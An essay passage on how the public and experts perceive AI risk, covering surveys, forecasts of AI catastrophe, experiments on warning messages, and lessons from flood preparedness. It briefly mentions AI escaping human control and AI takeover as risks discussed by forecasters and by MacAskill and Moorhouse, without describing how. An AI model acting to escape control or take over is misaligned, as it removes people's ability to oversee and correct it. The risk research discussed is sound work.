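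Worry also depends on more than probability. Researchers may name what they see at work, what they think they could fix or what was recently in the news, and an open question doesn't prompt them to think of extinction as a direct one does. If they worried in proportion to expected deaths, a 5% chance of losing 8 billion people would outrank nearly everything else on the list. Perhaps they don't worry in that way, or don't take their own 5% very seriously. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich suspects the latter. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said he doubted that most people answering such surveys were "performing a careful risk analysis". Another researcher, who had ignored an invitation to the AI Impacts survey, suggested that junior people and those keen to be heard are more likely to reply. The same could be true of the London survey.

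### Experts who expect more from AI and fear it less

Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 things AI might do or cause, from creating many jobs to considering humans a threat. Each person rated a random 15 of them on how likely, risky and beneficial they were, and on how good or bad they were overall. On average, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely than the public did, but also less risky and more beneficial. This suggests that expecting more from AI is not enough to make people afraid of it.

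A journal published the study in 2026, and Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, describes how each group weighed good against bad. In simplified form, a person's overall rating is

value = b × benefit − r × risk

where b and r are the weights she gives to each. Among the experts, b was about three times r, so one extra point of benefit made up for three extra points of risk. The public gave risk much more weight. Two people could therefore agree on exactly how dangerous a system is and still disagree about whether it's a good idea.

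The groups also disagreed about the facts. Petrova reports that the public had high expectations of existential threats and was deeply concerned about them, while the experts thought them very unlikely. Both groups saw serious danger in criminals using AI, and both liked the idea of AI making medical diagnoses. The public's ratings mostly stayed near a general level of concern, whereas the experts' ratings varied widely between scenarios. The experts' knowledge may explain this variation, but 119 experts rated 15 scenarios each, so only about 25 rated each scenario, and averages from smaller samples vary more.

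The answers date from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. The public sample was German, and most of the experts worked in Germany or the Netherlands. These experts saw less existential danger than the public did, whereas the XPT's AI experts saw slightly more than the graduates did, so experts are not consistently more or less worried than the public.

### Forecasts of major harm

The best evidence that the public underestimates the danger of AI is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the ninth wave of LEAP, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the probability that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

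Here the superforecasters, who in 2022 were far less worried than the experts about extinction, gave the highest figure. It is therefore hard to attribute the gap between the public and the specialists to experts with ties to effective altruism. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, and next most often from military systems.

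The experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens by 2050, it has an even chance of coming by 2035 and a one in four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying that one in four by their overall probabilities gives roughly a 16% to 18% chance by 2031. The Forecasting Research Institute gives no dates for the public, who put the overall probability at 35%. They may have given a lower figure because they expect slower progress, have more confidence in safeguards, or didn't think of accidents that destroy property without killing anyone.

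For much larger catastrophes, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years because of AI, the institute reports expert forecasts under two assumptions about the speed of progress, but none from the public:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five in the later columns and by more than twelve in the first. In their explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that speed is dangerous because it leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before a very large one could happen.

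These forecasts support the idea that people who expect slow progress should perceive less risk, but the effect may be modest. Suppose two people accept the experts' figures for 2100 and consider only the slow and rapid scenarios. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and gets an overall risk of 2.8%. The other gives it a 30% chance and gets 4.4%. Tripling the probability of rapid progress less than doubles the overall risk because the slow scenario also carries some risk.

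### Experts as a standard

Expert opinion is a good standard where experts have had a chance to learn from their mistakes. Brauner and colleagues note that health experts tend to take smoking and obesity more seriously than the public does, and those experts have millions of recorded deaths to go on. In studies of nuclear waste and nanotechnology, experts and the public disagreed partly because of their values. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to learn from. Many AI researchers have built their careers on the technology. Kestin and Soares suggest this could bias their estimates downwards, while their technical knowledge could push the estimates up.

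Experts therefore provide no usable standard for judging the public's view of extinction risk. In the XPT, the AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', and the tournament's short-term results can't show which group to trust. Anyone who claims that the public underestimates this risk has to choose one group of specialists over the other, and also choose whether 2% or 1 in 30 million represents the public's view.

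The question about major harm is a better test because two groups with different skills gave similar answers, about twice as high as the public's, and an event that kills 50 people will be much easier to recognise than a rising risk of extinction. Unless both groups are badly wrong, the public underestimates this kind of danger. A few of their forecasts can soon be checked. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

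## Whether warnings about speed change minds

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave catastrophe a higher probability when they assumed rapid AI progress than when they assumed slow progress. If other people reason the same way, and are calm mainly because they expect gradual change, telling them that change is near should worry them more. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to read different messages, so that any large difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to what they read.

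### Menon and Zhang's three dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test in March 2024, with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace people in jobs such as software engineer, legal clerk, teacher and nurse. The first group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, the second 2030 and the third 2060. A control group received no date. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated how worried they were about job loss, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

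The people who read the nearest date, 2026, were not the most worried. According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (The Journal of Politics, 2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies. As a group, the people who read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. They seem to have reacted to the news that AI would take jobs, and hardly at all to the date.

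*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, UC Merced, also reports that participants' own expected dates moved slightly. The summary gives contradictory accounts of worry. One passage says shorter timelines made people a little more anxious, while another says only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry.

Even if the 2060 result is correct, it doesn't show that distant dates worry people more than near ones. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) and the 2026 text raised it by 0.10. With about 610 people in each group, only the 2060 increase would be statistically significant, but the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance. With groups of that size, a study would also fail to detect a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two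 dates more often than not.

### Why the date mattered so little

Participants may not have believed the nearer dates. In March 2024, a forecast for 2026 meant that AI would become able to replace nurses and teachers in less than three years, which has not happened so far.

If people didn't believe what they read, the experiment hardly tested the premise, because the premise is about what people expect and Menon and Zhang could control only what they read. Suppose that worry rises by 0.02 standard deviations for every year by which someone brings forward her expected date. Moving the date from 2050 to 2030 would then raise worry by 0.4 standard deviations, which is substantial. But if a text brings the average date forward by only one year, worry rises by 0.02, and researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

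The text was also short, and participants read it once. Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes three earlier experiments by Zhang on workplace automation, in which raising people's awareness also did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers. Repeating warnings may not help much either, since the many public warnings of summer 2026 hardly changed the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good.

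Menon and Zhang concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn", but Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) managed to change such beliefs. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, they gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about the likely effects of automation on jobs. The information made people less concerned, although their reactions depended on their prior beliefs. Perhaps it is easier to reassure people about their jobs than to alarm them, or perhaps people find research on the labour market more credible than a date for transformative AI.

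The premise may also be false, and people may fear losing work to machines about equally whether they expect it in two years or thirty. This would be consistent with construal level theory, which predicts that people think more vaguely about distant events, not that they fear them less.

Expectations barely changed in this experiment, so the lack of change in worry is weak evidence against the premise. The premise would be false if worry stayed the same even among people whose expectations had changed a great deal. The result is better evidence against a common hope among campaigners that announcing a near date will alarm people.

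### Warnings of catastrophe

Menon and Zhang's texts were about jobs, while *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) tested warnings that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had another 4,800 Americans. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with opening lines that were all about existential danger, all about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

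Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely that outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table compares people who read about existential danger with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
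| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, about three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

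The headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, by about 7% of the five-point scale's range. But the headlines differed in how dangerous they made AI sound, not in how soon it would arrive. Hoes and Gilardi also decided after Study 1 that their question about capability might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so it is unclear which belief changed.

They mainly asked whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Only one result in the table suggests that it does, the lower rating for the impact of immediate harms in Study 2. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

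*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, treats this as a refutation of the claim that existential risk is a distraction. The post adds that Hoes had mocked such fears as "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had probably favored the opposite result. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Her caution seems right, because a person can rate both dangers 9 out of 10, while newspaper space and parliamentary time are limited. The experiments show that readers can hold both fears at once, but they offer little evidence about how editors and legislators divide that space and time.

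### Longer texts and political statements

People's views can shift more when they read more than a few headlines. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans a packet they called "Doomsday", with excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). The packet included a warning that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading it.

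Afterwards, readers took a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if the average view had changed than if it had stayed the same. Readers also had less faith in safety testing, and here the data were about 37 times more probable if the average view had changed. For the question of whether AI would equal or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, the data were about 7 times more probable if the average view had stayed the same. It was unclear whether readers became more afraid of losing control of AI.

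The result for safety testing is less certain because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. The later questions may have drawn more pessimistic answers regardless of the reading. The researchers also compared these readers only with their own earlier answers and did not check whether the change lasted. Still, the study shows that reading the packet in a single sitting can change someone's general opinion of AI. It can't show whether the warning about speed contributed, because the packet described both speed and danger.

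Another 718 people read neutral articles that either did or did not describe AI in human terms, such as "thinking". This wording made little or no difference, so the content of a text about AI probably matters more than its style.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political messages on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, while a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

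Menon and Zhang's forecasts had no such effect on policy views, probably for two reasons. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement combined its warning with a promise to protect workers. They also asked whether politicians should do anything at all, which is easier to agree to than a universal basic income. When they asked about particular policies, the pattern was less clear. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution.

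The same experiment suggests that beliefs about AI can change. People moved most after reading a statement that opposed their initial view, whether they had started out hopeful or pessimistic. A warning may therefore have little effect on a public that is already pessimistic. About two-thirds of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs before they read anything.

Stronger opinions did not lead to more political action. Overall, the statements made people less willing to sign a petition on the subject. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but about 3% did.

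### Making the danger personal

Putting a date in a paragraph is a weak way to make an event feel close. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried a stronger one, though on subjects other than AI risk. Participants filled in a form about their lives. An AI system used it to write the opening of a story in which a policy failure affects them, worked out what might happen next, and suggested phrases as they wrote the rest. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about the participant waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting the participant's daily life.

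Some participants instead read a prewritten story on the same issue, and others used the system to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the effect of the personal story in standard deviations.

| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with reading a ready-made story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
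| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with reading a ready-made story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

An effect of 0.67 means that the average person who wrote the satellite story supported protective policies more strongly than about 75% of those who wrote about something unrelated. For science funding, the equivalent figure is 54%, even though the stories made both problems feel closer by about the same amount. Making a problem feel closer is evidently not enough to make people want something done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less. But they also replaced their two policy questions with seven new ones between the experiments, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

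The stories generally had larger effects on people who knew little about the subject, and at the Harvard event, newcomers to the arguments likewise changed their estimates most. Almost everyone has heard of AI, which might leave less room for change, but many people may be less familiar with it than they feel. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, only 24% of the control group knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction.

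### Seeing and using AI

People who watch an AI system do their job can see what it can do without relying on a forecaster. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and others showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Demonstrations therefore look more promising than predicted dates, at least for changing what people want governments to do, but a video of what AI can do today doesn't show how fast it is improving.

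Using AI at work seems to make little difference to people's fear of losing their jobs. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that American workers see, on average, a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they use it at work. Users may see both impressive results and silly mistakes, whose effects on their fear could cancel out. People also choose their jobs and, to some extent, their tools, so the comparison can't show what would happen if a firm gave AI to workers who had never tried it.

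*Safety Nudges* (2026) reports a trial of warnings that appear while people use a chatbot. Participants came to see its answers as less reliable, but their overall trust in chatbots fell by only 0.07 points, which was not significant. One participant still had fairly high trust but was "more aware of when something may require a second look". A warning can therefore make someone read a chatbot's answers more carefully without changing her general opinion of AI.

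### Everyday harms or extinction

These results matter to campaigners who want the public to demand stricter rules for AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns should lead with harms people can recognise from their own lives, such as losing a job or a chatbot harming a child, rather than with human extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation and other organisations involved in campaigning and policy, so they have practical experience of the problem but also an interest in promoting their strategy.

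A June 2025 survey covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average. Yet respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. In a separate test of messages on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. A theme's performance depends partly on how well its message is written, but coming last in every group is still a poor result for the extinction argument.

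Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay less attention to things they can't relate to themselves.

The argument about death fits the evidence badly. It implies that people will dismiss warnings of extinction, but Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made readers take the danger slightly more seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues' own best example of a story that reached the public is also about a death. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news reports linked Adam Raine's suicide to a chatbot. The argument about exponential growth assumes that people misjudge figures that few of them ever see.

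The argument about personal relevance is stronger. It would explain why people responded to the news about Raine, and it fits the videos of AI doing workers' own tasks. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, may be a counterexample. Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with changing public opinion and policy, but they argue that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because people knew what had happened to Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of their own cities. They may be right, but the film may also have succeeded because it showed an unfamiliar catastrophe happening to ordinary families, which a film about AI could do too.

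The main objection to their strategy is that it may leave the larger risk unaddressed. They hope that concern about everyday harms will make AI a political priority and lead to rules that reduce every kind of AI risk. But politicians may give worried voters only what they ask for, and an age limit for chatbots or money for retraining would do nothing to stop a company from building a system it can't control. Even if a campaign about jobs mobilised three times as many people as one about extinction, it would do less to prevent extinction if fewer than a third of the measures it won addressed that danger.

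Some measures, such as independent safety tests before a company releases a model, would help with both present harms and the risk of extinction. A campaign that demanded these measures by name could gain the larger audience concerned about present harms while still working to prevent extinction. Campaigners may also be able to talk about both subjects, since talk of extinction did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. That finding does not show whether a campaign about jobs and children would reduce concern about extinction, which matters more for this strategy.

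### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have changed people's whole view of the future and then measured how dangerous they think AI is. Menon and Zhang changed a single date, Hoes and Gilardi changed how dangerous AI sounded, and the Doomsday packet combined danger with speed.

A better experiment could begin with a text that doesn't mention AI. One group might read Karnofsky's case for a growth explosion, and another an equally persuasive case that growth will stay slow. Researchers would first check that the two groups now expected different futures, because the experiment depends on that difference. They would then ask when advanced AI will arrive, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it arrives, and how likely such a catastrophe is overall. They would repeat the questions a month later.

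They would also need to ask people beforehand how dangerous they think advanced AI would be, since a description of faster change should alarm mainly those who already expect danger. Averaging across everyone could hide this difference, and may have done so for the effect of Menon and Zhang's dates.

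## From concern to preparation

Persuading people that AI is dangerous achieves little if they don't change what they do. Blaming poor preparation on complacency assumes that people who perceive more risk do more about it. Psychologists have studied this link between perceived risk and action for half a century, mostly with diseases, floods and storms.

### Threat and efficacy

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 to explain when people protect themselves. *Protection Motivation Status and Factors Influencing Risk Reduction Measures*, a study of households in Bangladesh, applies it to floods. For example, a woman who lives by a river judges how likely a flood is to reach her house and how much damage it would do, and fear can make the damage seem worse. She also judges whether a barrier across the front door would keep the water out, and whether she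 could install and afford one. She is most likely to act if she thinks that the threat is serious and that she has a remedy.

Someone who sees a serious threat and no remedy may do something that makes them feel better without making them any safer. According to *Expanding protection motivation theory*, Grothmann and Reusswig added wishful thinking as one such response when they adapted the theory to flooding, and also took account of people's past experience of floods, the cost of private measures and the reliability of public defences.

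Kim Witte, a communication researcher, built her extended parallel process model around the same problem. She introduced it in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, partly to explain why some frightening messages backfire. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes people who face a risk as trying to control either the danger or their fear. Which they choose depends on efficacy, as a summary by The Communication Initiative explains:

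| Perceived threat | Efficacy | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High or low | They ignore the message and never consider the remedy |
| High | High | They control the danger by protecting themselves |
| High | Low | They control their fear and ignore the danger |

According to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, people control their fear by denying the risk or distancing themselves from it emotionally. If this is right, a campaign that makes AI more frightening without giving people something useful to do could leave them less prepared. Randle and Eckersley's respondents who thought extinction likely were more inclined than others to look after themselves and their loved ones, and may have been controlling their fear in this way.

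Experiments only partly support the model. Frightening messages change behaviour more when they also tell people that the recommended action works, but telling people that they are capable of taking it seems to add little.

### Evidence from natural hazards

People who live with floods often know the danger and still do nothing about it. In 2013 Gisela Wachinger and colleagues reviewed European research on natural hazards and called this the risk perception paradox. *The Difficult Path from Perception to Precautionary Action* (Wachinger, Keilholz and O’Brian, 2018) explains that perceived risk and willingness to act usually rise together. But in some cases, people who trusted the authorities perceived more risk and were less willing to act, because they were waiting for the authorities to act first. Even people who are willing to act often don't.

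Bamberg, Masson and colleagues (2017) measured the strength of this link by combining 35 studies of flood prevention, with 35,419 participants. The precautions people took or intended to take had a correlation of 0.23 with the threat they perceived and 0.30 with their view of their ability to cope. Perceived threat therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in precautions, and perceived ability to cope for about 9%. A correction to the paper appeared in 2020, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

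These percentages make the link sound weaker than it is. Suppose half of all households see a high threat and half take precautions. A correlation of 0.23 would then mean that 61.5% of those who see a high threat take precautions, compared with 38.5% of the others. If the correlation reflects cause and effect, a campaign that led many more people to see a high threat could do some good.

Surveys may also understate how much perceived risk leads people to prepare, because taking precautions lowers the risk they perceive. A man who was worried about flooding last year may have moved his boiler upstairs and stopped worrying. A survey this year would record him as well prepared and perceiving little risk. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the same people about the risk before they prepare and about their precautions later.

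Other reviews give perceived risk more importance. *The antecedents of risk perception in the context of natural hazards* (Theodorou, Milani and colleagues) calls it one of the major determinants of how people cope. *Psychological influences and implications for household disaster preparedness* (2025) calls it crucial, but adds that its effects on particular precautions are diverse and complex. The disagreement is partly about wording, since a modest influence can still be a major one if all the others are modest too.

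How people feel about a danger may matter more than how likely they think it is. *Application of Behavioral Theories to Disaster and Emergency Health Preparedness* (2015) describes a tornado study of 715 people. Those who thought about tornadoes a lot, remembered being afraid or had bad feelings about them were more likely to have taken protective action. After the researchers controlled for other variables, neither perceived risk nor perceived control significantly predicted action. This result casts doubt on the ideas that better forecasts will prepare people and that efficacy is the whole answer.

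Research on climate change shows a similar gap between intentions and behaviour. In exploratory analyses, *From believing in climate change to adapting to climate change*, by van Valkengoed, Perlaviciute and Steg, found some support for a chain of influence. People who took climate change more seriously perceived more specific risks, had more confidence in protective actions and were more likely to intend to take them, but they were no more likely to take them. AI may be similar, since most people in Battiston and colleagues' experiment who said they would sign a petition never did.

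### Do worries compete?

Concern about AI could also not lead people to act because other worries displace it, an idea psychologists call the finite pool of worry. Weber (2006) describes an experiment in which Argentine farmers made the same planting decisions twice, the second time with a forecast of unfavourable weather. They became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed. Farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the climate, with a correlation of about −0.5.

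The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger test of the hypothesis, and the results mostly contradicted it. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four questions, respondents rated climate change as serious as before. Their rating of how serious it was for themselves and their families fell by only 0.1 points on a five-point scale. During lockdown, 55% called climate change a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% said the reverse.

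But people talked about it much less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but didn't worry about it less, so people's attention may be limited even if their capacity for worry is not.

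The evidence is mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, cite a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic and a rise in several other European countries. They also cite experiments in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced support for climate policies. In their own survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023, 52% said the war had completely changed their lives, yet 49% were rather or very worried about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change within three years. The survey has no pre-war figure for comparison, but if worry had a strict limit, one would expect people in a country at war to worry little about the weather.

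Limited attention could still hold back preparation. In an experiment reported by CU Boulder, people found an environmental risk more frightening, and more worth reducing, after briefly focusing on it. If the same is true of AI risk, a war or a recession could draw people's attention away from it without changing what they would tell a pollster about it. This may partly explain why so few voters who think extinction from AI is likely name AI as a top issue.

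People who do act may stop too soon, which Weber calls the single action bias. In the early 1990s, she found that farmers who were concerned about global warming changed how they farmed, changed how they sold their crops or lobbied the government, but rarely did more than one. She suggests that any one step was enough to relieve their worry. Some farmers may have had a better reason to take only one step, since a farm that can store grain may need crop insurance less. The bias would be clear, though, in a worker who takes a weekend course on chatbots, feels that she has dealt with AI and never builds up savings.

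### What people can do about AI

How useful a personal step is depends on the AI risk it is meant to address. Savings help with job loss, whether AI or an ordinary recession causes it, but they take time to build. Someone who starts saving a tenth of her take-home pay needs nine months to put aside one month's spending. After two years she would have less than three months' worth, and reaching six months' worth would take four and a half years.

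New skills are a less certain protection, because nobody knows which ones will keep their value. A truck driver who fears self-driving trucks could train for two years as a bookkeeper and find that AI has automated bookkeeping before trucking. He may be able to finish the course and still doubt that it would help. Telling him that driverless trucks will arrive sooner would not remove that doubt.

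A private citizen can buy practically no protection against an AI system that escapes human control. She can only press companies and governments to act, and her effect will be tiny unless many others join her. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI, was making a reasonable judgement about efficacy.

Concern about AI is most visible in political demand, with majorities in favour of slowing AI development. This fits the finding in *Relationships between climate change perceptions and climate adaptation actions* (van Valkengoed, Perlaviciute and Steg, 2022) that beliefs about climate change were linked more consistently to policy support and information seeking than to household measures such as a green roof. However, people who want to do more than endorse a policy in a survey need to find a politician who will act.

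In the September AP-NORC poll, Boston 25 News reports, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, was frustrated by the president's opposition to regulation and doubted that the Democrats would do better. "You're all just sitting there," she said. Some people who live behind flood defences don't prepare because they trust the authorities. For the roughly four in ten Americans who trust neither party on AI, a more plausible explanation for not preparing is that they doubt they can do anything effective.

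Polls offer little evidence of what people have done to prepare for AI. Researchers could learn more by asking people whether they have changed their savings, training or vote because of AI in the past year. They could ask employers whether they have a plan for an attack by AI agents and when they last tested it. They could also count the government safeguards that are working, rather than those ministers have announced.

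Institutions can do far more than individuals. A hospital manager can pay for backups that an attacker can't reach, and a government can require safety tests. But institutions are often slow. In June 2013 a severe flood on the Danube endangered the Bavarian city of Regensburg, and the state planned 12 more polders, which are basins that hold flood water until the peak has passed. People near the proposed polder at Katzau feared that groundwater would flood their cellars. One participant asked why poor communities should suffer to protect richer ones downstream.

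The Bavarian environment ministry brought in mediators in 2014. They held regular meetings where mayors, farmers, environmental groups and engineers helped build a computer model of the groundwater and checked it against the 2013 flood. Wachinger and colleagues argue that this created trust, though Wachinger was one of the mediators. The process was still under way when their article appeared in December 2018, five and a half years after the flood. Over five and a half years, an AI capability that doubled every four months would grow about 90,000-fold.

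### How fast growth shortens the warning

Suppose that a capability doubles every d months and that a safeguard takes L months to build. To be ready in time, people must start when the capability has reached this fraction of the dangerous level:

2^(−L/d)

If a capability doubles every four months and a safeguard takes 12 months to prepare, work on the safeguard must start three doublings ahead, at one-eighth of the dangerous level. Waiting until the capability reaches half that level leaves only four months. The table shows when work has to start in other cases.

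| Doubling time | 6-month safeguard | 12-month safeguard | 24-month safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 7 months | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| 4 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

When the capability is at one-eighth of the dangerous level, the danger looks remote to anyone who expects linear growth. The capability has risen by one-sixteenth of that level in the past four months, and at the same pace it would need another 56 months to reach it. A planner who makes this forecast and updates it regularly would start work only when the capability reached 40% of the dangerous level, because only then would she expect to have just 12 months left. She would actually have a little over five, so her safeguard would be ready almost seven months late.

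Building the safeguard is only part of the work. If testers need two months to measure the capability and legislators need six to agree on what to do, the whole process takes 20 months and must start at one thirty-second of the dangerous level. The doubling time may also shrink. If the next three doublings take four, three and two months, people who started at one-eighth will have nine months instead of 12.

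Nobody knows exactly what the dangerous level is, either. If an estimate is four times too high, then at this pace the capability will become dangerous eight months earlier than expected. And if the capability levels off before it becomes dangerous, people who started preparing at one-eighth of the dangerous level will have built something they didn't need.

### Preparing without knowing the date

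Planners can prepare without agreeing on a forecast by comparing how each measure would turn out in several possible futures. The hospital manager, for example, might consider one scenario for the next three years in which AI progress is slow and attacks on hospitals stay rare, and another in which progress is rapid and attacks become common. She would then estimate the total cost of each option in each scenario, including the damage it fails to prevent.

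| Option | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1 million | $30 million |
| Offline backups and regular drills | $2.5 million | $18 million |
| Rebuild the whole network | $12.5 million | $14 million |

Backups and drills have the lowest expected cost if the chance of rapid progress is between about 11% and 71%, even though they are not the cheapest option in either scenario. Two board members who put that chance at 20% and 60% could therefore still agree to fund them. Such measures are especially valuable for AI because even specialists' forecasts differ so widely.

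Where the best choice depends on how fast AI advances, planners can decide in advance which sign they will act on. A government might commit to requiring stricter security at AI companies once a model completes a certain kind of hacking task without help. This would partly answer Yudkowsky's complaint that AI has no fire alarm, because people would have agreed beforehand what counts as one. But they might still ignore it. A company that promised to stop at a certain test score will be under great pressure to decide that the test was flawed once its model reaches that score.

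The sign also has to come early enough. If a safeguard takes 12 months to put in place and the capability doubles every four, a commitment to start at half the dangerous level leaves only four months, so the safeguard will be late even if people keep the commitment. Tests can also become unreliable before the capability reaches the agreed level. METR considers its own time horizon estimates unreliable above 16 hours, so a government that planned to act at 40 hours might never get a clear sign.

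Rehearsals show whether a plan works. A hospital that runs one ward for a day using only paper records might find that staff cannot locate the forms, or that the backup list of patients' allergies is a month old. Rehearsals also give staff practice, which a leaflet cannot, and that practice should raise efficacy.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply this kind of thinking to a much larger upheaval. They describe "grand challenges" that rapid AI progress could bring, including AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, extreme concentrations of power and the treatment of digital minds. People might hope to leave some of these challenges to a superintelligent AI that shares human values and can solve them better than humans can.

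They explain why this won't always work. Some challenges will arise before such a system exists. Some opportunities will close early. For example, countries might agree to share control of a powerful technology while none knows who will lead, but refuse once one is ahead. Early decisions also set precedents that are hard to reverse. And some work takes years, as the Danube polders do, so even a brilliant adviser can't make up for a late start.

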